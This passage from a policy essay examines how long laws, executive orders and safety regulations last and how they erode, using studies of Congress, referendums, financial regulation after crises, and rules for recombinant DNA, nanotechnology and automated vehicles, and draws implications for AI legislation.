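The largest campaigns for repeal have also been highly visible. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identified three major drives to repeal domestic policies since 1900. One ended Prohibition in 1933, fourteen years after the states ratified it. Another failed to remove a clause in the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act that lets states restrict union membership requirements, and the third was the campaign against the health care law. Mayhew and Yan chose these cases partly from sharp rises in the number of newspaper articles containing both "Congress"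 and "repeal", a method that favors campaigns that attracted attention. Still, they found no major drive that went unnoticed, which is at least consistent with Ragusa's use of attention. They conclude that a law can still be open to revision after Congress enacts it.

### Laws that pass by compromise

Researchers disagree about whether laws last longer when one faction writes them or when several do. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable. A mixed coalition has to leave more questions open than a united majority, which can write a law to protect what it wants. Ragusa, by contrast, found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, although the difference appeared only after he had followed them for long enough.

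The two results are compatible because Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, including those that strengthen a law, while Ragusa counted repealed provisions. A compromise might leave many details to adjust but give both parties a reason to keep the rest. If so, an AI law that passed with votes from both parties during a scare would probably be amended many times. That could help the law keep up with a technology that changes every few months, though opponents could also use amendments to weaken it.

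In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed 2,059 federal domestic programs rather than statutes. They found that a program was more likely to shrink or end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from what it was when the program was created. A program needs money every year, so Congress can end it without repealing the law behind it. The regulator in the three December 2026 bills would have the same weakness, because a later majority could keep the statute but refuse to pay for the people who evaluate models.

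### Executive orders and agency rules

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, but most executive orders last much longer. The main study, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017), applied survival analysis to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended Thrower's data to 2021 and found that about 75% of all orders had never been revoked. *Between Two Fires*, which also counts amendments and suspensions, found that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31%.

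Many of these orders were administrative, and nobody had a reason to object to them. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". The number of administrative orders may also explain why Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports almost the same annual average of reversals after a change of party (7.8%) as after a transition within one party (7.1%). The few orders that set contested policy can follow a quite different pattern. Presidents Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden each changed the policy on foreign aid to groups that provide abortions, and nearly every change reversed the previous president's position.

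Lowande and Poznansky found that an order lasts longer if it has results that a successor can't easily undo. Orders that immediately released, moved or changed the use of government property or staff were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked. After a change of party, successors mainly revoked orders with continuing effects. An order requiring AI companies to report every new model would have continuing effects, so a hostile successor would gain something by revoking it. An order setting up a laboratory for testing models might leave equipment and published results behind. Part of the 9-point difference may arise because successors have less reason to revoke an order once it has done its work.

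Even an old executive order on a contested subject can be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky cited President Clinton's order on environmental justice as one that had survived two presidents who opposed its aims. Trump revoked it in January 2025, when it was almost 31 years old.

Agency rules normally take longer to withdraw, but those issued near the end of a presidential term can be cancelled more quickly. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that under the Congressional Review Act a new Congress can cancel rules issued in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. Cancelling a rule requires only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation. For the Congress that began in 2025, Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump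 administration* put the cutoff at August 16, 2024.

This could affect the SAFE AI Act. If Congress passed it in December 2026, most of its measures would start in June 2028. A regulator that finished its standards on time would beat a similar cutoff that August by about two months. If it missed that cutoff, a new president and Congress could cancel the standards in early 2029 without changing the Act, though they might not want to. Brookings counts only three rules cancelled this way under Biden, even though his party controlled both chambers when he took office.

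### What would have happened without the law

Counterfactual persistence is the difference between a policy's chance of being in force if it passed and its chance if it failed to pass. Survival figures measure only the first. Suppose Congress passes an AI law in 2026 that stays in force for twenty years, but would have passed a similar one in 2028 anyway. Passing the law in 2026 then adds only two years of protection, even though the law survives for twenty.

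The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used close votes to estimate how long laws last. The abstract of his study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes data on more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. He compared policies that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold on either side. A proposal with 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one with 49.5%, so if only one is law decades later, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

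After 100 years, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. About half of the winners still in force would therefore have been in force even if they had lost that vote, because many losing proposals passed later, mostly in the first few years or decades. The gap was also more than 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years. If it stayed at 40 points or more throughout the century, winning added at least 40 years in force, on average, over that period.

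Freitas-Groff thinks the full figure is probably at least 100 years, but that estimate extends the trend beyond the data. Organizations that assess political campaigns have often assumed about five years. His results suggest that this is much too low, at least for referendums.

Losing campaigns often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that places where a vote on land conservation narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on average than places where it narrowly passed. Allowing for repeated attempts, Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance that the policy is in force later by about 60 percentage points, if nobody else would have proposed it. A lower figure is more relevant to AI legislation in Congress, where several groups already have bills.

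These results support legislating during a policy window more strongly than the survival studies do. Many laws could survive for decades even if missing a window only delayed them briefly. But more than 60% of the proposals that narrowly failed in Freitas-Groff's study were not in force a century later. If Congress passed the weak bill that Hashim criticized, or a broad preemption of state AI laws, that mistake would probably last too.

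### Fading attention as protection

Freitas-Groff attributes most of this persistence to falling salience, meaning that people think less about a policy after the vote. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. Opponents of a policy that passed move on, as do supporters of one that failed. He found no sign that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that having a policy in place built support for it over time.

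The last point conflicts with Ragusa's argument that laws create groups that defend them, but both could be right about different laws. Federal subsidies pay large sums to identifiable people and companies, while many state referendums do not. A safety rule is usually more like those referendums, so it may have to rely on its opponents losing interest.

AI laws may be less durable because their opponents may not lose interest. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less if they had received heavy news coverage before the election cycle or if they directly affected more people. Coverage before the campaign roughly indicates how much interest a subject usually attracts, and constant coverage gives both sides repeated chances to return to it. The difference was not large, but AI will probably be in the news for years, and its developers can afford to lobby when the public is not paying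 attention.

How long a law lasts may depend more on the level to which attention falls back than on how high it rises. The more a rule constrains powerful companies, the less likely it is to be protected by being forgotten. A requirement to report accidents to a regulator could pass during a scare and then drop out of sight. A law that lets officials halt the release of popular products would return to the news every time they used it, and the industry it threatened would be unlikely to forget it.

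### How far the results apply to technology rules

Evidence from referendums may overstate how long acts of Congress last, because laws passed by voters can be harder to change. In California, for example, the legislature can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. Congress can amend its own laws without voter approval. But Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of state legislation, acts of Congress and foreign referendums, so the use of referendums is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

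However, he also found that failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw something similar with taxes. When he counted these weaker versions, he found that the long-run effect of the first vote might largely disappear. Legislators can easily adjust AI rules in the same way, by changing the size of a fine, the number of companies covered or the severity of a test, without giving up the main idea. A failed AI bill might therefore return as a milder law, in which case the original vote would have affected how strict regulation was more than whether it existed.

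Close votes are also an unusual sample. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that persistence after 100 years was about 25% lower for proposals with more than 55% support, because a popular proposal is more likely to pass eventually. Public concern about AI could have the same effect, although a bill can be popular with voters and still never reach a vote in Congress. He had too few cases of any one type to say whether policies on a subject such as pollution, let alone AI, followed a different pattern.

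Obsolescence is another difficulty. When Freitas-Groff removed policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of winning grew, because states often delete such policies from the statute book. Removing them is reasonable in a study of political durability, but a technology rule is harder to separate from its technology. If a law covers only models built one way and developers switch to another, it may stay in force for decades, and count as a success in a study of persistence, without applying to any model that matters.

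None of these studies measured expectations of a technology, so none directly tests whether a trough makes repeal more likely. A crash could bring a new party to power, and the studies of Congress suggest that this would put a recent law at risk, whatever people thought about AI. A crash could also shift attention to unemployment or bank failures, leaving the AI law in place. Federal law could also preempt state AI laws.

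For AI, the first ten years after a law passes matter more than the century-long results. Ragusa found that the risk of repeal was still rising during that decade, and a capability surprise soon after a crash would fall within it. If Congress repealed an AI law in 2036, Freitas-Groff would eventually count it as a policy that had not persisted, even though it might have been in force for several of the surprises it was meant to address.

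## How rules weaken without being repealed

Most of the laws in the survival studies stayed in force, but a rule can erode without being repealed when delays, exemptions, higher thresholds or weak enforcement reduce its effect. Premise 4 could therefore be mostly wrong about repeal and still right about how much protection remains. The best records of erosion come from financial law, where legislatures have often passed rules after a crash and officials have loosened them once markets recovered.

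### The regulatory sine curve

Coffee (2018), a Columbia law professor, calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve" in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. A crisis makes voters angry enough to outweigh the financial industry, and the legislature passes a major reform. When the crisis ends, the public turns to other things, but the industry keeps lobbying legislators and the agencies that write the detailed rules. In an earlier summary, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee says that agencies usually carry out the law half-heartedly first, then enforcement becomes "tepid", and finally the legislature cuts back the law itself.

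Financial rules pass after a crash, when investors' expectations are low, and weaken during the next boom. This is nearly the reverse of premise 4, in which troughs undo the rules that legislatures passed at peaks. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, attributes the financial pattern partly to people judging danger by recent and vivid examples. After several good years, both regulators and bankers underestimate the chance of a crash. Premise 4 fits this history only if its peaks and troughs are in public alarm. If AI rules followed the financial pattern, a long boom without accidents would threaten them more than a fall in business expectations would.

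McDonnell also points out a limit to the comparison. Financial rules are closely tied to the market cycle because they exist to prevent crashes. A crash in AI shares would harm investors without showing that AI models were dangerous, so it might produce new rules for investors and none for AI safety.

### Why organized groups usually win

Coffee's explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million a year each and saves 100 million households $20 a year each. The rule saves households $2 billion a year in total and costs the banks $1 billion. If one bank spent $20 million on lobbying and got the rule removed, it would recover the money in less than three months. A household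 has little reason to give up an evening to defend $20, since it would get the same $20 if other people did the work. A bank could also leave the lobbying to others, but in a group of ten the other banks would know it hadn't contributed.

Banks lose their advantage during a crisis, when ambitious politicians, whom Coffee calls political entrepreneurs, take on the work of organizing the public because the cause has become popular. The banks regain their advantage when those politicians move on.

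Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others, have an additional problem because they restrict lending, and nearly everyone likes easy credit. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2014) describes an example. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required companies that package mortgages for sale to keep 5% of the risk, except on loans that regulators defined as safe. In 2011 regulators proposed that a safe loan should need a 20% down payment. Consumer advocates and community activists joined the housing industry in lobbying against this, and the final rule in 2014 required no down payment. Olson's theory doesn't explain this result well, because groups that speak for the general public were on the winning side. A rule that kept a popular AI product off the market might face a similar alliance of developers and customers.

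### From the South Sea Bubble to Dodd-Frank

Coffee's oldest example of his curve is the Bubble Act, which banned new joint-stock companies without a royal charter. Parliament passed it in June 1720, during the boom and months before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed, although Coffee describes it as a furious Parliament's response to the collapse. Coffee himself notes that the company supported the act to keep out competitors. The ban lasted until 1825.

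After the crash of 1929, Congress created federal securities regulation and separated commercial from investment banking through the Glass-Steagall Act. Coffee says these laws survived largely untouched until the 1980s, when regulators began to loosen them. McDonnell puts the start of deregulation in the early 1970s. By either account, officials had been weakening Glass-Steagall for at least a decade before Congress repealed the separation in 1999.

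The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 crisis, began to weaken much sooner. It put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under close supervision, with stricter capital requirements and regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. In 2018 Congress voted to raise the threshold in stages to $250 billion, which released around two dozen banks. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

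Coffee concedes that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, but he thinks $250 billion may be too high, because Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before 2008, would have fallen between the two. Economic growth explains little of the increase. The American economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that grew at the same rate would have risen to just under $70 billion.

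The pay rules are Coffee's clearest case. Dodd-Frank required six agencies to curb bonuses that encourage bankers to take dangerous risks, and Congress never repealed that requirement. A 2011 draft would have made large banks hold back part of their executives' bonuses for several years, but it let each bank's board decide which traders and other employees the rules covered. The agencies never adopted that draft or a revised version from 2016, and the Trump administration dropped the project. Several of the agencies tried again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve, though the law requires all six to act together.

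Coffee's other examples vary in strength. The Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading for their own profit, took effect only in July 2015. Regulators later dropped a presumption that any position a bank held for less than 60 days broke the rule. Some American banks avoided derivatives rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries. Coffee also reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, brought only 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of 2018, down 67% from a year earlier. But half a year is too short to establish a trend.

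Congress tried to protect one part of Dodd-Frank, the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by funding it through the Federal Reserve so that later Congresses couldn't cut its money in the annual budget. In 2018 Coffee already considered the bureau inactive under a director who had called it a "sick, sad joke". In 2025 another hostile director told its staff to stop most work, and Congress nearly halved the limit on its funding. The bureau still existed, but its independent funding had not protected it from its own leadership or from a new statute.

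Olson's logic can't explain why the 1930s laws lasted about half a century and Dodd-Frank only a few years, because banks were better organized than the public in both periods. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more obvious villains, and that bankers could later promise easier lending in return for deregulation. Party control explains the difference at least as well. Democrats passed the main laws of the 1930s and then held at least one chamber of Congress for all but four years until 1995. They lost the House less than six months after Dodd-Frank became law. But party control doesn't explain everything, since the pay rules first stalled under the president who had signed Dodd-Frank, and senators from both parties voted for the 2018 rollback.

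### Romano's iron law

Romano worries about the opposite problem. Her "iron law" has four parts. Congress passes major financial laws in crises, before anyone properly understands what went wrong. It therefore adopts proposals that people had already prepared, often for other problems. The resulting law contains mistakes, which are unavoidable in markets that change quickly. The mistakes stay in place because the American system makes any law hard to change. In her view, each crisis adds more rules, so regulation keeps accumulating and becomes less effective.

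Romano's evidence in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* is the time Congress took to correct laws that many people agreed were flawed. She counts eleven years for fairly small changes to a 1977 law against foreign bribery, and more than six decades for the repeal of Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking. The second figure does not account for the loosening that came before repeal. She also assumes that the separation was a mistake. McDonnell thinks she is probably right, but notes that some very good economists disagree.

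Romano and Coffee draw opposite conclusions from the same provision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies, led to a requirement that auditors check a company's internal controls. This cost small companies more than Congress had expected. Coffee says legislators and regulators "quickly cut back" the requirement, while Romano complains that Congress took eight years to exempt only the smallest firms. Both accounts are fair, because the board that oversees auditors relaxed its own standard within about three years, but Congress did not amend the statute until 2010.

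Coffee and Romano also interpret delay differently. Four years after Dodd-Frank passed, agencies had missed 45% of its deadlines. They had finished 52% of the 398 rules it required and had not yet proposed 24%. Coffee would expect lobbying to cause such delays. Romano agrees that lobbying was intense, but thinks the number and complexity of the rules would have slowed the agencies anyway. Comparing equally complex rules that faced different amounts of opposition could help settle the question.

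### What evidence would separate the two views

McDonnell's article offers a way to see how both could be right. He treats a financial law as many separate provisions. If A is how strict provision i is in practice and O is how strict it ought to be, then he defines two totals:

E = Σ (Aᵢ − Oᵢ)

S = Σ (Aᵢ − Oᵢ)²

E measures whether regulation is too strict or too weak overall, and S measures how far individual provisions are from where they should be. Suppose one provision is 3 units too strict and another is 3 units too weak. E is zero, so the law looks about right, but S is 18. Romano could be correct about the first provision and Coffee about the second.

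Nobody agrees on the ideal values, so researchers can't calculate E or S directly. They could instead list every provision of several crisis laws as passed, score how strict each was in practice every year, and record who paid for it and who benefited. Coffee's theory predicts that provisions which are costly to organized groups will weaken first, even if they work well. Romano's predicts that most provisions will hardly change, including those that independent reviewers consider mistakes. The list would have to include every original provision because Coffee mostly discusses those that weakened and Romano mostly discusses those that lasted.

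The cases so far fit Ragusa's point that laws last when they create groups that will defend them. Federal deposit insurance, which benefits banks as well as depositors, has survived since 1933. Sarbanes-Oxley audits give accounting firms steady work. Limits on bankers' pay had no comparable defender. An AI law's audit requirements might likewise outlast its limits on how quickly model capabilities grow, regardless of which did more for safety.

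McDonnell finds that regulation increases over the long run. Even after decades of loosening, American finance had many more rules just before Dodd-Frank than before the 1930s, so erosion seems to remove only part of what a crisis adds. He concludes that crises usually produce too much regulation and booms too little, with the average about right, though he admits that the evidence can't settle the matter.

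### Europe's slower retreat

Coffee noticed in 2018 that Europe had not cut back its financial rules as the United States had. He suggested that the European Union's divided institutions slow both reform and its rollback. No single party can take control of the whole system, and no single election can change who runs it, so lobbyists who win over one national leader still have to persuade many others.

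Rules on bankers' pay support the second half of his claim. In 2014 the EU capped bonuses, normally at 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Britain opposed the cap and challenged it in court, but could remove it only after leaving the EU, when it no longer needed other countries' agreement. It abolished its cap in October 2023, while the EU kept its own.

The first half of the claim is weaker, because Europe acted faster on bankers' pay. EU rules that made banks delay part of their bonuses took effect in 2011, the year American agencies published the draft they never adopted.

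Europe has also retreated further since Coffee wrote. It postponed new capital rules for banks' trading business until 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own and European banks feared a disadvantage. In 2024 the EU passed a law making large companies check their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. It delayed the law within a year, and in December 2025 its negotiators agreed to raise the threshold from 1,000 employees to 5,000. The EU has also delayed parts of its AI Act. Coffee allowed that Europe's retreat might not have begun yet, which now looks at least partly right. Divided institutions that can protect a rule from one hostile government can't protect it when most governments are worried about competitiveness.

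### Silicon Valley Bank

Erosion would matter less if new shocks reliably restored weakened rules. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was a good test of whether they do. The bank's chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold. After Congress did so in 2018, the bank grew from about $70 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic in May. All three had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range in which the 2018 law had ended automatic close supervision.

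The Federal Reserve's own review that April blamed the bank's managers, its supervisors and the weaker rules. It found that the 2018 law and the rules that followed had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. But those rules might not have saved it. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall, so they would probably have missed the bank's biggest weakness. Supervisors had also found many problems without making the bank fix them promptly, which stricter rules alone wouldn't have changed.

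Within days of the failures, Democrats introduced a bill to reverse the 2018 changes, but it never passed. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements, which make banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money so that they can absorb losses. The main requirements would have applied to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The plan was partly a response to the failures, but it was also meant to carry out the last part of the Basel agreement, an international deal that followed the 2008 crisis. Banks campaigned hard against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a much smaller increase, which regulators never adopted.

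In March 2026 regulators replaced the plan. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, welcomed the change in its commentary *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new version would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%. On December 1, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, expected a final vote by the end of the year.

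In September 2026, the Federal Reserve also voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to seek comments on its scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) said the changes would make the tests more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. If a bank's estimated loss rose from 3% to 5%, its requirement would at first reflect a 4% loss. Averaging delays reductions as well as increases, so it doesn't necessarily weaken the tests overall, but it gives a bank that quickly becomes riskier an extra year before the full requirement applies.

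Thresholds are also moving again. In October 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Banks had hoped that regulators would tie the thresholds to economic growth (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*). By December the Federal Reserve was considering adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026). Regular adjustment can keep a rule aimed at the same kind of bank, but a large increase just before the adjustments begin would weaken the rule permanently.

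Less than four years after three large banks failed, American capital rules were about to become looser than they had been before the failures. Regulators had guaranteed all deposits at the first two banks, which limited the damage and probably also public anger. A larger disaster might have produced a lasting reform, as the 2008 crisis did for a few years. But this case is good evidence that a shock can confirm that a rule is too weak without leading the government to restore it, particularly if few voters lose money and control of the government changes soon afterwards.

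### Means of erosion

The financial cases provide a checklist for other safety rules:

| Means of erosion | Financial example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rules | Bankers' pay | Share of required rules in force |
| Delay | Volcker rule, five years after Dodd-Frank | Time until the first binding duty |
| Higher thresholds | $50 billion to $250 billion | Number and market share of companies covered |
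| Exemptions | Smallest firms and Sarbanes-Oxley audits | Share of risky activity covered |
| Self-assessment | Boards choosing which traders the draft pay rules covered | Who decides whether a duty applies |
| Lower standards | 2026 capital plan | Required level of protection |
| Weak enforcement | Fewer SEC actions | Inspections, cases and penalties |
| A disabled agency | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Staff, budget and work completed |
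| Court rulings | 2011 decision against an SEC rule on electing directors | Duties still in force after lawsuits |
| Relocation | Derivatives trades through foreign subsidiaries | Share of activity outside the law's reach |
| New products | Credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against unpaid debts | Share of the market the law doesn't cover |

These measures are more useful together than separately, because a change in one can have a harmless cause. Penalties might fall because companies have started to comply, and a higher threshold might correct an early mistake. If penalties, inspections and the number of companies covered all fell while the industry grew, erosion would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would need to record the starting values when the law passes, since both its defenders and its critics could later choose a baseline that suits their argument.

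Relocation and new products can weaken a rule even if its text stays the same. Regulators in the 1990s had little authority over credit default swaps, and the industry defeated an attempt to regulate derivatives more closely. As a result, the market grew largely outside rules that Congress had written for older products.

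## Safety rules for four earlier technologies

Banking was already an old industry when legislators wrote the laws described in Coffee's history, so those laws are weak evidence of how governments treat new technologies. Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, automated vehicles and cryptocurrency were all new, and each excited some people and frightened others. For each, the useful facts are when expectations and attention peaked, when the main safety rules passed, what happened to those rules when expectations fell, and what governments did when the technology or its failures surprised people. The date of a peak depends on the measure, because share prices, public hearings and internet searches can peak years apart.

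### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different organisms. They often put the result, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might spread disease or resist antibiotics. In 1973 researchers at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy's panel recommended postponing certain experiments. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Their report recommended matching the containment of each experiment to its possible hazard, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a history written for Congress. Containment could be physical, with features such as airlocks, or biological, using weakened organisms that would die outside the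 laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

Scientists had started on the rules for recombinant DNA research well before most of the public heard about the danger. The guidelines made the front pages, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contentious hearings about research at its universities, and four congressional committees held hearings in 1977. Measured by those hearings, attention peaked about a year after the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts twelve bills introduced in Congress between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed laboratories,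 and one approach was to halt the research until someone had assessed the risk. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Members disagreed about whether to trust scientists and whether to override local rules. The peak in attention produced some local ordinances but no federal statute.

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than Congress could revise a law. The first revision still took two and a half years, partly because the 1976 text had no procedure for making one. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH finished it in December 1978.

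NIH then loosened the rules quickly. The 1978 version eased containment for experiments with *E. coli*. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements again for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used. It did the same for other host organisms that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Five years after they appeared, the guidelines no longer applied to most of the field. In 1981 two prominent biologists proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. But in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and they are still in force.

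New evidence explains much of this. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that K-12 was too weak to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice. No experiment anywhere had caused the feared harm. NIH also began with the strain it knew most about, as would be expected if it was following the evidence. It published its first proposed revisions in September 1977, while Congress was still holding hearings.

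Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. She argues that the science alone does not explain the policy, because much uncertainty remained when governments relaxed their rules. Money was also at stake by then. The Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms in June 1980, and shares in Genentech, the leading company in the field, doubled on their first day of trading that October. Several industrialized countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. This fits Wright's view that they were competing, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they were responding to the same experimental results.

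Fading attention probably affected how quickly NIH loosened the rules more than whether it did. NIH had reason to avoid appearing lax while Congress was considering a new regulator, and most of the loosening came after the bills had died. But the process was still public. NIH had to publish proposed changes at least 30 days before its committee met, the meetings were open, and six of the 14 members who joined in December 1978 were not biologists. If NIH had relaxed the rules just as quickly for untested organisms, that would be better evidence that fading attention had an effect. The changes for other hosts in November 1980 might be an example, but confirming this would require checking what NIH knew about each host.

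Premise 4 does not fit this history, because hopes for the technology were rising while the rules weakened. *Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) found that coverage of biotechnology from 1970 to 1999 was overwhelmingly positive and emphasized scientific progress and economic prospects. Coverage departed from this pattern only when cloning became controversial in the late 1990s.

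The main failure came much later and in a different form. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The guidelines required researchers to promptly report serious harm to patients, but NIH found that they had done so in only 39 of 691 cases in trials using the same type of virus. Two years before his death, NIH had given up its committee's power to approve such trials. After the death, federal officials halted gene therapy trials at the university and tightened monitoring elsewhere. They had a reporting duty to enforce because the guidelines still existed, but that duty had protected few people while nobody enforced it.

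### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a meter, where familiar substances can behave differently. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that tiny self-replicating machines might escape human control. The next year the National Science Foundation predicted a market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. Investors' enthusiasm faltered in August 2004, when Nanosys, the best-known start-up, cancelled a share offering of about $100 million. Federal research funding still grew from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010.

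Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in late 2003, about eight months before Nanosys cancelled its offering. The act authorized roughly $3.7 billion over four years. It also called for research on ethical and environmental concerns and a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines. But it did not restrict any product or require any company to test one. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this from a wave of enthusiasm, in which officials build institutions to promote a technology. The act's spending authority ran out in 2008 and the Senate never passed a replacement, but Congress kept funding the research.

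Safety rules came later and attracted much less notice. In January 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to voluntarily submit information on their nanomaterials. Twenty-nine companies and trade associations had done so by December, and only four companies had agreed to develop new data. The agency estimated that it had no information on roughly 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Nanotechnology companies faced less pressure than the companies that had voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines. Many of those earlier companies worked with universities that had to comply, and Congress was threatening to legislate.

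In May 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes, thin hollow fibers, caused asbestos-like damage in mice. That October EPA announced that it would generally treat carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so companies had to notify it before making them. The agency had already been considering the question, so the study may not have prompted the announcement. EPA didn't need a nanotechnology law because it could act under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress wrote before carbon nanotubes were a commercial product.

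Governments kept adding binding rules on nanomaterials after most of the excitement had gone. A 2009 European Union law required companies to notify officials about many nanomaterials in cosmetics and to name them on labels. In 2017 EPA began requiring makers of nanomaterials to report what they knew about them, mostly just once. The EU added specific requirements for nanomaterials to its general chemicals law from 2020. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide, a white coloring that contains nanoparticles, as a food additive because experts could no longer rule out damage to DNA. None of these rules depended on a boom, but they are fairly modest, and several apply to only one use of a material. A frightened legislature in 2003 might therefore have passed something stronger, though it is impossible to tell from this case whether it would have lasted.

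### Automated vehicles

Gartner placed autonomous vehicles at the peak of its hype cycle in 2015. By another measure, the peak came in 2018, when Morgan Stanley valued Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, at $175 billion. The bank cut its estimate to $105 billion in 2019. Companies also left the field. The number with a California permit to test vehicles with a driver on board has fallen from a high of 58 to 36, according to a California State Assembly paper.

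California passed its main law on automated vehicles in 2012, before either peak. The law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for testing and selling them. The DMV allowed tests with a human driver in 2014 and tests without one in 2018. Companies needed a DMV permit for both kinds of test, and the DMV could suspend a permit if it thought a vehicle was unsafe.

Congress tried to legislate between the two peaks. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee unanimously approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, the following month. Both would have required companies to report to the federal government on how they were handling safety. The House bill would also have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that didn't meet existing standards, and would have barred states from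 setting their own rules on design and performance. It was meant at least as much to speed up driverless cars as to make them safe. Several Democratic senators considered the Senate version too weak and stopped it from passing quickly.

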